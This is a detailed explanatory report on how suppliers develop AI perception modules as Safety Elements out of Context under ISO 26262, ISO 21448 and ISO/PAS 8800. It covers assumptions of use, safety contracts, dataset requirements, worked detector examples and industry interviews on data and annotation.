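# Safety Element out of Context for AI perception modules supplied to automakers

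## How a component is developed before its vehicle is known

A Safety Element out of Context (SEooC) is a safety-related component that a supplier develops under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, before knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier documents its assumptions about the vehicle and develops the component to fit them. An automaker that buys the component must check that those assumptions hold for its car. Microcontrollers and communication software are typical examples. Suppliers can also develop perception modules this way. These modules are software that uses a trained model to turn data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the road scene, and their behaviour is harder to specify in advance.

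### The normal path

ISO 26262 applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the standard's guidelines volume, explains why the car industry needed its own version. IEC 61508 suits one-off or low-volume systems, such as industrial plant controls, which engineers install and then validate on site, but carmakers have to validate before mass production starts. IEC 61508 also has no specific requirements for development shared by several companies.

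ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which Ward (2025), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, a presentation from the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, traces to random hardware faults and systematic defects. It does not cover a system's nominal performance. A camera system that works as designed but misses a cyclist at dusk has a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm without a malfunction. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies.

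Development under ISO 26262 normally starts from the vehicle. The automaker first defines the item, meaning the system or systems that implement a vehicle-level function such as braking or steering. It then carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. For each possible malfunction of the item in a given driving situation, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how likely people are to be exposed to the situation, and how far the people involved could still control the outcome. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Events rated below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

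Every hazardous event with an ASIL gets at least one safety goal, from which engineers derive requirements level by level. In ISO's airbag example, one hazard is that the bag inflates when it should not, so the safety goal is that it inflates only in a crash that calls for it. The functional safety concept defines the functionality needed to achieve this, for instance a redundant check on whether the vehicle is in a collision. The technical safety concept specifies how to implement that functionality, in this case with two independent accelerometers with different orientations and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the bag inflates. Engineers then derive hardware and software safety requirements from the technical safety concept. After implementation, they test and integrate from components to the item to the whole vehicle, and assemble a safety case, a structured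 argument backed by evidence that the result is acceptably safe.

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) mainly sets how rigorously developers must guard against systematic errors. It includes numerical targets only for random hardware failures, whereas IEC 61508 states its levels in probabilities. In practice, developers choose their methods using tables in ISO 26262, which mark each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each ASIL. They must give a rationale for departing from a recommended method.

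ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a best-practice guideline from the German electrical industry association, states that vehicle approval does not depend on ISO 26262, which is neither an EU nor a UN regulation. The guideline still concludes that compliance is necessary, because most contracts with electronics suppliers call for it and the industry regards it as the minimum for the state of the art.

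### Starting from assumptions

A supplier that sells one component to many automakers has no item to start from. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) gives the commercial reason, which is that suppliers of sensors, control units and software cannot always predict the final vehicle architecture or the situations in which it will operate. More fundamentally, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues stress in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that safety is a property of the whole system, so a failure that endangers people in one machine can be harmless in another. Until the vehicle is known, the supplier has no hazard analysis, and therefore no safety goal from which to derive the component's requirements.

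According to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), a paper on configurable chip designs, Clause 9 of Part 10 lets the supplier make assumptions about the safety requirements that higher design levels would place on the element, and about the design outside it. The element may be a system, a hardware component or a software component, and Clause 9 contains an example of each. The element can form part of an item but is never an item itself.

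Part 10 is guidance only. If it conflicts with another part of the standard, the other part prevails. For validating SEooC assumptions in the target vehicle, Part 8 of the same edition (ISO, 2018) refers readers to the safety management requirements in Part 2.

The supplier first assumes what the automaker would have learned in the concept and system design phases. Šljivo and colleagues list this information: the item's purpose and functionality, its operating modes, the applicable laws and standards, operational and environmental constraints, interfaces, and the results of the hazard analysis with its ASILs and safety goals. The supplier uses these assumptions to derive assumed safety requirements and choose an ASIL for each. For example, a camera supplier might assume that a future car will require a frozen camera image to be reported within 100 milliseconds, at ASIL B. It might also assume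 that the automaker will mount the camera behind a part of the windscreen that the wipers reach. This second example is an assumption of use, a condition that the automaker must meet for the supplier's safety claims to hold.

From there, development is much like that of any other component. The supplier designs the component, then tests and analyses it with the rigour the assumed ASIL requires. If the product is configurable, the supplier should also verify every possible configuration of its parameters or argue why fewer will do, according to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage*. This assumes that the parameters can be listed, as they can be for a chip.

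The supplier finishes with two documents, a safety case and a safety manual. In the safety case, the supplier argues that the component fulfils the assumed requirements. The safety manual gives the automaker those requirements, the assumptions of use and the instructions for integration. The chipmaker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines assumptions of use as assumptions about the conditions in which a customer uses the semiconductor component.

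### What the automaker has to do

The supplier's ASIL claim for an SEooC is valid only if the assumed environment matches the target system. The ZVEI guideline describes integration as a "non-trivial task" and warns that customers easily overlook the effort. The chip-design paper says instead that an SEooC can serve as a "plug and play device", but the guideline is more reliable on this point because some twenty electronics and software firms wrote it from practical experience.

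Under the guideline, the automaker does its own hazard analysis and derives its own software safety requirements before it integrates the component. It compares these with the assumed requirements in the safety manual, then checks that the vehicle satisfies every assumption of use. If the component does not cover a requirement, the automaker has to fulfil it elsewhere in the project. Throughout, it has to follow the manual's instructions, which can include running its own tests, and justify any departure from them.

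When something does not match, ZVEI says the automaker can either add safety measures around the component or conclude that it is unsuitable. Šljivo and colleagues give more specific options in a technical-report version of their paper. The integrator can redesign the system, for example by adding a wrapper that converts signals into a format the component accepts. It can also have the component modified, or replace it. Under the standard, such a mismatch starts an impact analysis, which examines which earlier results the difference invalidates.

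A component can also do more than the vehicle needs. A supplier that builds for many customers will include functions that some of them never use, and ISO 26262 treats these as unspecified functions in the finished vehicle. Removing the code, as aviation projects do, creates a special version for one customer, which loses the benefit of the component having been qualified for use across many projects. ZVEI therefore suggests ways to ensure that the unneeded code stays inactive. The automaker can monitor the program's control flow, have the compiler remove uncalled functions, or measure coverage to confirm that the application uses only the intended interfaces. These methods all assume that an unwanted function is a separable piece of code, which is less plausible for a neural network that learned to detect pedestrians and traffic signs with the same weights than for a protocol stack.

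Soon after the standard's first edition, engineers at Audi, Infineon and other organisations objected to the handover itself. Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012), in *Safety Element out of Context*, worked through a driver for electric motor control and found that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to allocate responsibility along the supply chain. For example, an automaker can confirm in good faith that it meets the requirement "the camera shall have a clear view" but interpret it differently from the supplier who wrote it.

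ISO 21448 has a parallel arrangement for functional insufficiencies. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to a trajectory planner, the software that computes a vehicle's path. Under this arrangement, the supplier documents its assumptions and the triggering conditions it has identified, which are the circumstances that expose an insufficiency. The automaker checks the assumptions at vehicle level. A perception supplier will usually need both procedures, because its module can miss a pedestrian even when no part is broken.

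### Agreements between the firms and split ASILs

For ordinary joint development, ISO 26262 (Part 8, Clause 5) provides for a development interface agreement, which is more direct than working from assumptions. In it, the customer and supplier set down who is responsible for what, from the concept phase to decommissioning, and which documents they will exchange. The rules apply at every tier, so a supplier needs such an agreement with its own subcontractors. Before choosing a supplier, the customer must also evaluate whether the firm can develop elements of comparable complexity and ASIL.

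An off-the-shelf SEooC is exempt from Clause 5, so the clause does not require the two firms to agree in writing who checks which condition. The safety manual, which only one of them writes, has to assign those checks instead. ISO limits the exemption to hardware elements and software components that the supplier did not build to order for specific safety requirements, such as communication stacks, operating systems and software libraries. Project-specific modifications are allowed if the element's specification covers them. A supplier that retrains a perception module to meet one automaker's safety requirements has arguably gone beyond such modifications and would need an agreement.

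ASIL decomposition also affects what a supplier can assume. Part 9 of the standard allows designers to meet one safety requirement with two sufficiently independent elements, so that one or both of them need less rigour than the original ASIL demands. A requirement at ASIL D can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. Engineers keep the original level in parentheses. B(D) denotes a requirement that the developer fulfils with ASIL B methods in the service of a safety goal rated D. (The standard also prints a bare ASIL in parentheses to show that a clause is only a recommendation at that level; the two notations are unrelated.)

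A supplier that offers a camera module for use at ASIL B(D) assumes that another element in the car, perhaps a radar, will meet the other ASIL B(D) requirement, and that the two won't fail for the same reason. The supplier can't test either assumption, so both belong among the assumptions of use. An automaker that buys the module because it is advertised with ASIL D, but doesn't provide the second element, has an ASIL B component.

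### Other ways to reuse a component

The SEooC route requires the supplier to develop the component under ISO 26262 from the start. Software that already exists can instead be qualified under Part 8, Clause 12, where the user specifies what the component must do and verifies that it does so. The proven-in-use argument, in Clause 14, relies on field data from a component already in service and an analysis of any changes since. Each retraining of a perception model would count as such a change, so a good road record does not automatically apply to the next version.

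*Certify the Uncertified* (2022) examines whether Jailhouse, software that partitions a computer so that critical and non-critical programs can share it, could become an SEooC even though it was not written for vehicles. According to the paper, this is possible if an assessor accepts the original development as compliant, but certification was still a long way off.

Ward observes that the qualification clause was written for historical use cases, while companies now want to bring in large existing software such as Linux. He says the user of any existing component, including an SEooC, has to show that it can fulfil the allocated safety requirements at their ASIL and that it has the architectural properties the design needs, such as not interfering with other software. ISO has added a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8926, for complex pre-existing software. The draft requires classifying the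 software, analysing its impact, and evaluating its suitability if its class needs that.

### The third edition

A new edition of ISO 26262 may change some of this. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), the draft of the new guidelines, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) went to ballot the same day. Ward expected publication in the last quarter of 2027. The draft Part 10's scope statement repeats the 2018 wording, and Part 8's still lists distributed development, software qualification and the proven-in-use argument. Neither scope statement indicates a change to the SEooC guidance.

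Most of the changes that commentators have announced do not concern SEooC. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), which does not list SEooC among the changes, predicted that the software part would adapt its requirements to machine learning, with guidelines on training data and alignment with ISO/PAS 8800, the December 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute, gives Part 3 the working title "Product development at the item level" in place of "Concept phase". The new title bears on Ward's question of what counts as an item once a few central computers run functions that each used to have their own control unit. If the item becomes harder to delimit, so does the context that a supplier has to assume.

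The industry will probably need the procedure before the new text is ready. ELISA Project's *The SEooC concept driven into extreme* (2024), the notice for a seminar by a Volvo Cars engineer, predicted that SEooC would become more important as highly automated cars arrive, and that the industry would work out the "how-to" along the way.

### Assumptions as contracts

Šljivo and colleagues had already tried to supply some of that guidance. They object that the standard has developers consider, assume and validate information about the context without instructions for doing so. They propose writing the assumptions as safety contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the component's surroundings and G is a guarantee about its behaviour that holds if A is true.

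A component's contracts, each pairing an assumption with a guarantee, can be strong or weak. A strong contract (A, G) must hold in every system in which the supplier intends the component to work. If a component has strong contracts with assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, it may be used in any system where all of those assumptions are true, and in no others. A weak contract (B, H) describes behaviour that only some of those systems need or can support. The component guarantees H when B and all the strong assumptions are true. An automaker may leave B unmet, but then it cannot use H in its safety case.

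The worked case is a software component that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader to a stored position. The researchers developed it out of context and reused it in two machines from one product line, a giant loader for closed construction sites and a small one that also works in public places. They assumed two hazards, unintended movement of the arm and hydraulic leakage, and derived six software safety requirements, five at ASIL B and one at ASIL A. Six contracts cover these requirements.

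| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee | Giant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | Speed limit parameter between 0 and 20 km/h | Component switches off above the limit | Met | Met |
| 2, strong | Control lever signal within ±1 rad | Component switches off if another input is out of range or the driver moves the lever | Met | Met |
| 3, strong | Timer set to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's full raise time | Component switches off if the movement takes longer | Met | Met |
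| 4, weak | No wrong values from angle sensor or stored position | No wrong value in the command to the hydraulics | Not met | Not met |
| 5, weak | No spurious start request, no missing lever signal | No spurious command | Met | Met |
| 6, weak | Sensor accurate to 0.02 rad, actuation to 0.01 rad, stored position exact | Arm stops within 0.04 rad of its target if the command is accurate to 0.01 rad | Not met | Met |

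The strong contracts allow different settings. The speed limit is 20 km/h for the giant loader and 10 km/h for the small one. The giant loader's arm takes about 10 seconds to rise under full load, so its timer must be set to between 10 and 12 seconds. The small loader's arm is twice as fast, so its range is 5 to 6 seconds.

Contract 6 shows why the weak kind is useful. The tolerances of sensor, actuation and command add up to the permitted 0.04 rad. The small loader needs precision, so engineers fitted a better angle sensor and protected the stored position with an error-detecting code, which satisfied the contract. Contract 4 required a complete absence of wrong values, which would have been too expensive, and it was not used in the safety argument. In the giant loader, a badly aimed arm is not a safety matter because people stay out of the way and the work is coarse. The precision requirement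 was therefore lowered to QM and removed from the safety case.

Each contract also points to its evidence, such as unit tests, an inspection report or an analysis of how failures spread through the component. Software can then assemble part of the safety case for a particular machine from the contracts that hold for it. This adds to the standard by linking each requirement to the condition on which it depends and the test that supports it, so the automaker can see which claims are affected when a condition fails. However, the method's inventors carried out the demonstration themselves, on two related machines, and did not measure whether the method saved effort or caught mismatches that an ordinary review would have missed.

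The researchers consider it unreasonable to formalise all safety-relevant information, so their contracts mix formal conditions with prose that people must review. An engineer must still match the assumed requirements to the actual ones and judge by inspection whether a set of contracts is sufficient for a requirement. The method also needs contracts for the rest of the vehicle, because other parts must guarantee what the component assumes.

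Šljivo and colleagues let assumptions cover the properties of the system's other hardware and software components, such as the accuracy of an angle sensor, which its manufacturer can guarantee. This leaves another gap for perception modules, which also depend on conditions such as rain, worn lane markings and low sun. These conditions are not properties of any component, and no supplier in the chain can guarantee them in a contract.

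## Worked examples and tests of learned perception modules

A supplier can list conditions such as rain and low sun in its safety manual, but *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) raises the harder problem that perception may be impossible to specify completely. It credits this point to earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues. ISO 26262 assumes that developers fully specify a component's behaviour and then verify each step of the design against that specification. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a pedestrian, because rules capture only part of the category and people also rely on examples. In a learned module, the training set takes the place of the specification, and it is always incomplete.

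The problem Salay and colleagues describe also applies to SEooCs, although they were not writing about them. If a supplier filmed all its pedestrian footage in summer, its module depends on an assumption about clothing that no engineer wrote down. The automaker cannot check this assumption because it is missing from the safety manual.

Despite this objection, engineers can still trace a broad requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, write detailed requirements for the data, and check the data against them. They can also use partial rules, such as having the software reject any detected pedestrian taller than nine feet. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend relaxing the demand for a complete specification where a function depends on perception. They doubt that more training data alone would make errors rare enough at high ASILs, and would require fault tolerance, such as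 a second pedestrian recogniser with a different model and training set.

### The reply in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and works with partial specifications of this kind. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British standards body BSI, restates the main requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. Developers first define the input space, the range of scenes and data formats that the AI system has to handle. The scenes come from the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which the driving function is designed to work. The formats include image size and resolution. Developers then derive safety requirements for the AI system, and dataset requirements traceable to them.

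They must also tell the developers of the surrounding system where the AI system falls short, including any part of the input space where it does not meet its requirements. For an SEooC, the safety manual is the natural place for this list. An automaker that reads "misses one pedestrian in ten in heavy rain" can lower the car's speed in rain or switch the function off. However, the list contains only the insufficiencies the supplier has found, so it could still omit the summer clothing.

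In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional code inside the module, such as image pre-processing. Their example is an AI estimator of battery charge, for which a simple monitor can use voltage and temperature to block a dangerous output. A camera module has no equivalent monitor, because no simple measurement reveals a cyclist that the camera has missed.

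ISO leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level, so the AI system's safety requirements have to come from outside. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) criticises this arrangement, drawing on experience with BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. The paper argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, but that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains how to do this for Level 3 and above. The gap matters less when a driver supervises and can correct mistakes.

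Werling and colleagues illustrate the breakdown with a simplified example in which a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which gives estimated miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the car misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure. A camera supplier cannot do this calculation for a car it does not know, because it lacks the other sensors' miss rates and, as with a split ASIL, cannot test whether the sensors fail independently.

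In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) examine a module that decides whether a car is on a motorway where hands-off driving is allowed. Their hazard analysis rates wrong activation as QM, below any ASIL, but ISO 21448 still calls for a risk assessment because someone could be hurt. They then derive requirements for at least 99% correct classifications, no more than one false classification in ten hours, and a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, five scores a second add up to 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% requirement would then allow 1,800 errors in the period where the second requirement allows one, so a supplier has to state what it counts as one error.

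ISO acknowledges in the specification's introduction that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) likewise finds that the specification sets out what developers must achieve but leaves open how to verify and quantify it. ISO now lists the specification as "to be revised".

### BSI's traffic-sign detector

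Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera module that detects stop signs for an autonomous driving platform. The safety analysis starts with the number of missed stop signs that is acceptable per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins leaves unspecified, and arrives at three requirements for the module:

- It must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
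- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The first requirement is measured per frame, but the danger comes from missing a sign entirely. A module that misses every sign in one frame out of twenty would meet the requirement, and the car would still stop. A module that never detects one sign in twenty, perhaps because a branch covers it, could also reach 95%, so the automaker needs to know which kind of module it is buying.

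Developers can't train directly towards requirements like these, so Hawkins translates them into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score for object detectors that runs from 0 to 1. The detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence value. A box is correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is large enough. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more of the real objects (higher recall), but usually makes more of the boxes wrong (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the mean is taken over the object classes.

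A single score makes it easy to choose between models, but two models with the same score can make different errors, with one missing more signs and the other detecting more that aren't there. Overlap in an image also doesn't measure distance in metres. Hawkins accepts that developers must justify 0.90 by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements.

The score also has to hold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The example requires data on every viable combination. There are 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each of the dataset's 43 sign classes needs its own examples. Some combinations cannot occur, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images.

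Those images come from German roads, although the car is meant for the UK. The developers remove signs that the UK does not use, but this does not add the British signs that are missing from German roads. To balance the data, they also merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. The target car's camera differs from the one that took the images, which Hawkins accepts because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. Heavy rain is too rare in the images, so the developers add synthetic examples, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. Training starts from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes.

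For verification, people outside the development team assemble a separate dataset with extra images of extreme conditions. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5 but scores lower in thicker haze. The haze is a simulated fog effect, so an automaker would still have to relate the setting to visibility on a road.

Hawkins wrote the example to illustrate the process. It covers a single pass through development for a known system, whereas a real project would repeat the steps many times. The example is therefore evidence of how the documents fit together. The earlier safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, provides similar evidence, since it covered only a minimal operational design domain (ODD) in simulation.

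### The same detector without a known vehicle

Hawkins derives the 80 metres from assumptions about the car's top speed and its worst braking performance. A supplier offering the detector as an SEooC would have to choose those values itself and publish them. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. Suppose the supplier assumes a delay of 1 second and gentle braking at 3 m/s². Then 80 metres is enough up to about 69 km/h. At 90 km/h the car needs about 129 metres, so an automaker that wants to use the detector on faster roads cannot rely on the 80-metre requirement, even if the detector meets it perfectly. The delay also has to include the frames that the car's software needs to confirm a sign.

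This is a good assumption of use because the automaker knows its cars' speeds and brakes and can easily do the calculation. The requirement on false detections also contains an assumption about the car. If it allows false signs in 1% of frames, a camera running at 30 frames per second could report one about every three seconds. The car's software must therefore ignore isolated detections, and the safety manual must state this as a condition.

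Fog is more difficult. In Hawkins's example, the module's developers can negotiate with the system's designers, for instance to limit operation to a certain level of fog. An SEooC supplier has no system designers to negotiate with, so it can only state the limit in the manual, and the automaker must then find a way for the car to recognise when the fog is too thick.

The choices about data vary in how well an automaker could check them:

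| Data choice | What the automaker could check from a safety manual | What it would need beyond the manual |
|---|---|---|
| German images | Countries, road types and sign classes, against its own market | Tests on local signs that the dataset lacks |
| Different camera | Resolution, lens, mounting height and image processing | Recordings from the camera in its own car |
| Manual labels | Labelling rules and the error rate in the supplier's sample | A sample of images to label again |
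| Synthetic rain | The share of synthetic images in each condition | Real footage of heavy rain to compare results |
| Weights from a truck | The name and version of the starting model | Records of the data that trained it |

A manual can show whether the supplier's data covers the right countries and conditions, but mostly not whether the data is good enough. The problem is worst for weights, because the truck's network was trained on images that the new dataset requirements do not describe, and its camera probably sat higher above the road.

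The automaker should also ask how the supplier separated training images from test images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists independence among the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800. A supplier violates it by putting neighbouring video frames into different sets, or by recording both sets on the same streets. The test set then contains signs nearly identical to those in the training set. In online mapping research that the paper reviews, scores dropped significantly when researchers tested on places absent from the training data. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, and a manual would need to add whether frames of the same physical sign could be in both sets.

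### One guarantee per driving situation

Even with good data, a single detection rate reflects the supplier's mix of conditions, which may differ from the automaker's. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes dividing the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and writing a safety contract for the module. The contract states assumptions about how likely each situation is and gives a separate guarantee for the module's behaviour in each one. Herd and colleagues designed the method to learn from vehicles in operation and do not discuss SEooCs, but a supplier could include the same guarantees in a safety manual.

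Each guarantee records how much evidence supports it. If the module detects r people in a situation and misses s, then

- belief that it works is b = r / (r + s + 2),
- disbelief is d = s / (r + s + 2),
- uncertainty is u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The three add up to 1. The expected detection rate is b + a·u, where a is the rate engineers assume before they have data, here 0.5. When there is little evidence, u is large and the expected rate depends mostly on this assumption, which hardly matters after thousands of detections.

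Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with failure rates they had set themselves, and the method recovered those rates in all eight situations. They then trained YOLOv12, an object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images labelled with weather and time of day. On the 10,000 validation images, they obtained these results for people:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
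|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled rate barely reflects the collapse in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people were in fog. Those 22 are also a weak basis for a guarantee. Even if they are treated as independent cases, the detection rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, and people in the same image are not independent. For trucks on foggy nights, Herd and colleagues had a single case, which the detector missed. The method gives an expected rate of 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667, so the estimate mostly reflects a lack of data.

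Recombining the guarantees for all situations gives the same average as pooling, 0.653, because both calculations use the same frequency for each situation. The uncertainty is about 21 times as large as in the pooled estimate because it accounts for the limited evidence for rare situations and doubt about how often they occur.

The greater benefit for an automaker is that it can weight the miss rates for each condition by its own driving mix. Suppose a module misses 1% of pedestrians on clear days, 4% at night and 10% in heavy rain. If 90% of encounters happen on clear days, 8% at night and 2% in heavy rain, it misses 1.42% overall. With a mix of 60%, 30% and 10%, the same module misses 2.8%, nearly twice the rate. If the supplier publishes only the 1.42%, an automaker with the second mix cannot calculate its own rate. The mix has to count encounters with pedestrians rather than distance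 driven, since a car can cover many kilometres of motorway at night without meeting any.

The method counts every miss equally, although overlooking a distant, half-hidden person is less serious than overlooking someone directly ahead. The rate of 65% on clear days therefore does not measure how often a car would hit someone. The method also depends on both firms sorting scenes the same way. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the guarantee for fog became too optimistic, especially where data was scarce. Each further condition multiplies the number of situations, as in BSI's example, and leaves more of them with little data. A situation that nobody thought to define gets no guarantee, so the objection from Salay and colleagues still applies. Herd and colleagues tested one component on its own and left combining contracts across a vehicle to future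 work.

### Retraining after a mismatch

If the second automaker decides that 2.8% is too high and that neither a lower speed nor another sensor will solve the problem, the supplier has to retrain the module. It must revise the input space and the dataset requirements, collect and label new data (including images of rain), train the model and verify it on independent data. The automaker then has to validate the result in its vehicle. According to Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues' summary of ISO/PAS 8800, any modified AI system also needs new approval before it goes back into operation. In their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) expect this to take far more time and resources than rewriting code.

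The supplier can't limit its tests to rain, either. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different model even from the same data, and that two models that behave alike may differ greatly inside, so earlier safety assessments are hard to reuse. A version that improves in rain could get worse at night. The supplier would have to test the new version in every situation again and issue a new safety manual, and each automaker that adopts it would have to repeat its own checks, even if its cars are rarely driven in heavy rain.

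## Interviews with automakers and suppliers about data and safety standards

A supplier can include in a safety manual only what it can write down, and for a learned module that includes a specification of the data. In *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners in the Swedish car industry how their firms specify data and annotations, the labels that identify what each image contains. They found widespread difficulty with both.

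Between December 2021 and April 2022, the researchers held seven group sessions with 19 people from three automakers, one supplier and one annotation company. They then presented preliminary findings to a workshop of 25 people from industry, five of whom had been interviewed, and asked the group to vote on which topics mattered most.

The interviews describe the situation more than two years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. Only one of the five companies was a supplier, so the buyers' view probably dominates. Such interviews can show where work gets stuck and why, but not how common a problem is or whether another way of working would produce safer modules.

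### Specifying data and labels

Developers often arrive at the right dataset iteratively. They train a model, look at where it is uncertain, collect more data of that kind and train again. The data specification is therefore finalized late, and participants had no settled idea of what belongs in it. Some described the amount and distribution of the data, while others described properties such as brightness and pixel density.

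Heyn and colleagues also found that data selection was opaque. If nobody records why a team included some images and left out others, an automaker can't tell whether a gap in the data was deliberate. The researchers recommend making these decisions traceable in the safety case.

The firms also had no shared measure of variety in datasets. One interviewee asked how to tell whether a dataset contains enough children and enough variety among them. Counting images doesn't answer this, because a thousand pictures could show children of similar height in similar clothes. Another interviewee said that deciding where to collect data requires knowing where the function will be used. An SEooC supplier has to assume where that will be, so any measure of variety it adopts would depend on that assumption.

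The main problem with labels was inconsistency. One team had seen the same type of object labelled as different classes in different images because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the instructions differently. The team considered this worse than a box drawn two pixels off. Guidelines also did not specify whether unsure annotators should guess or mark the object as unclear. A firm that buys labelled data without a description of the labelling process has little basis for judging how reliable the labels are.

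The workshop's votes produced this ranking:

| Theme | Votes cast | Highest-ranked topics |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 46 | Data selection 13%, data variation 11% |
| Annotation | 31 | Consistency 16%; correctness, quality and ground truth 13% each |
| Business relations | 46 | Tools 22%, transparency 20%, collaboration 15% |

The percentages imply more precision than the vote counts support. Annotation consistency came first with five votes, while the next three topics received four each, and data selection received six votes to data variation's five. The clearest result is in business relations, where tools, transparency and collaboration together received 26 of the 46 votes.

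Later interviews found similar problems. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, mostly held in late 2024 and early 2025. One participant said that automakers' requirements pass through several firms and reach annotators incomplete or altered. Another had used a list of object classes from the United States that did not include trams. If the safety manual listed the classes, an automaker could notice that trams were missing, but it could not tell that an instruction had changed on its way to the annotators.

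A companion paper, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), lists the same interviewees, so the two count as one body of evidence. It reports that firms now keep annotation guidelines under version control and combine their own rules with published standards. That is more structure than the 2023 study described, though one participant still could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. The 2023 and 2025 papers share some authors, and many of the participants came from the same regional industry, so the papers' agreement is weaker confirmation than separate groups would provide.

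The researchers also sorted annotation errors into 18 types and showed the list to four practitioners. An automaker's safety expert compared it to a catalogue of failure modes and thought it would help in reviewing suppliers. The list could give an automaker and its supplier a common vocabulary for a safety manual, although nobody has yet tested whether reviewers who use it catch more errors.

Automation has changed the labelling problem since 2022. A participant in the 2026 master's thesis by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld said that labelling, long a human task, could now be automated effectively. Automatic labels may reduce disagreement between annotators, but they can also repeat one mistake throughout a dataset. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues had seen annotators trust a tool's output too readily.

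Even within one firm, people can mean different things by an independent test set. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers from two perception teams at one automaker about overlap between training and evaluation data. Machine learning engineers saw overlap as a fault in how the data was split, while designers and verification engineers thought about whether the tests covered enough scenarios. One engineer had pooled images from all the vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. The team noticed the resulting overlap long before production.

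Ten people at one company are a small sample. Unlike colleagues, though, an automaker that reads "independent test data" in a supplier's manual may not be able to ask the writer what it means.

### From purchasing to joint development

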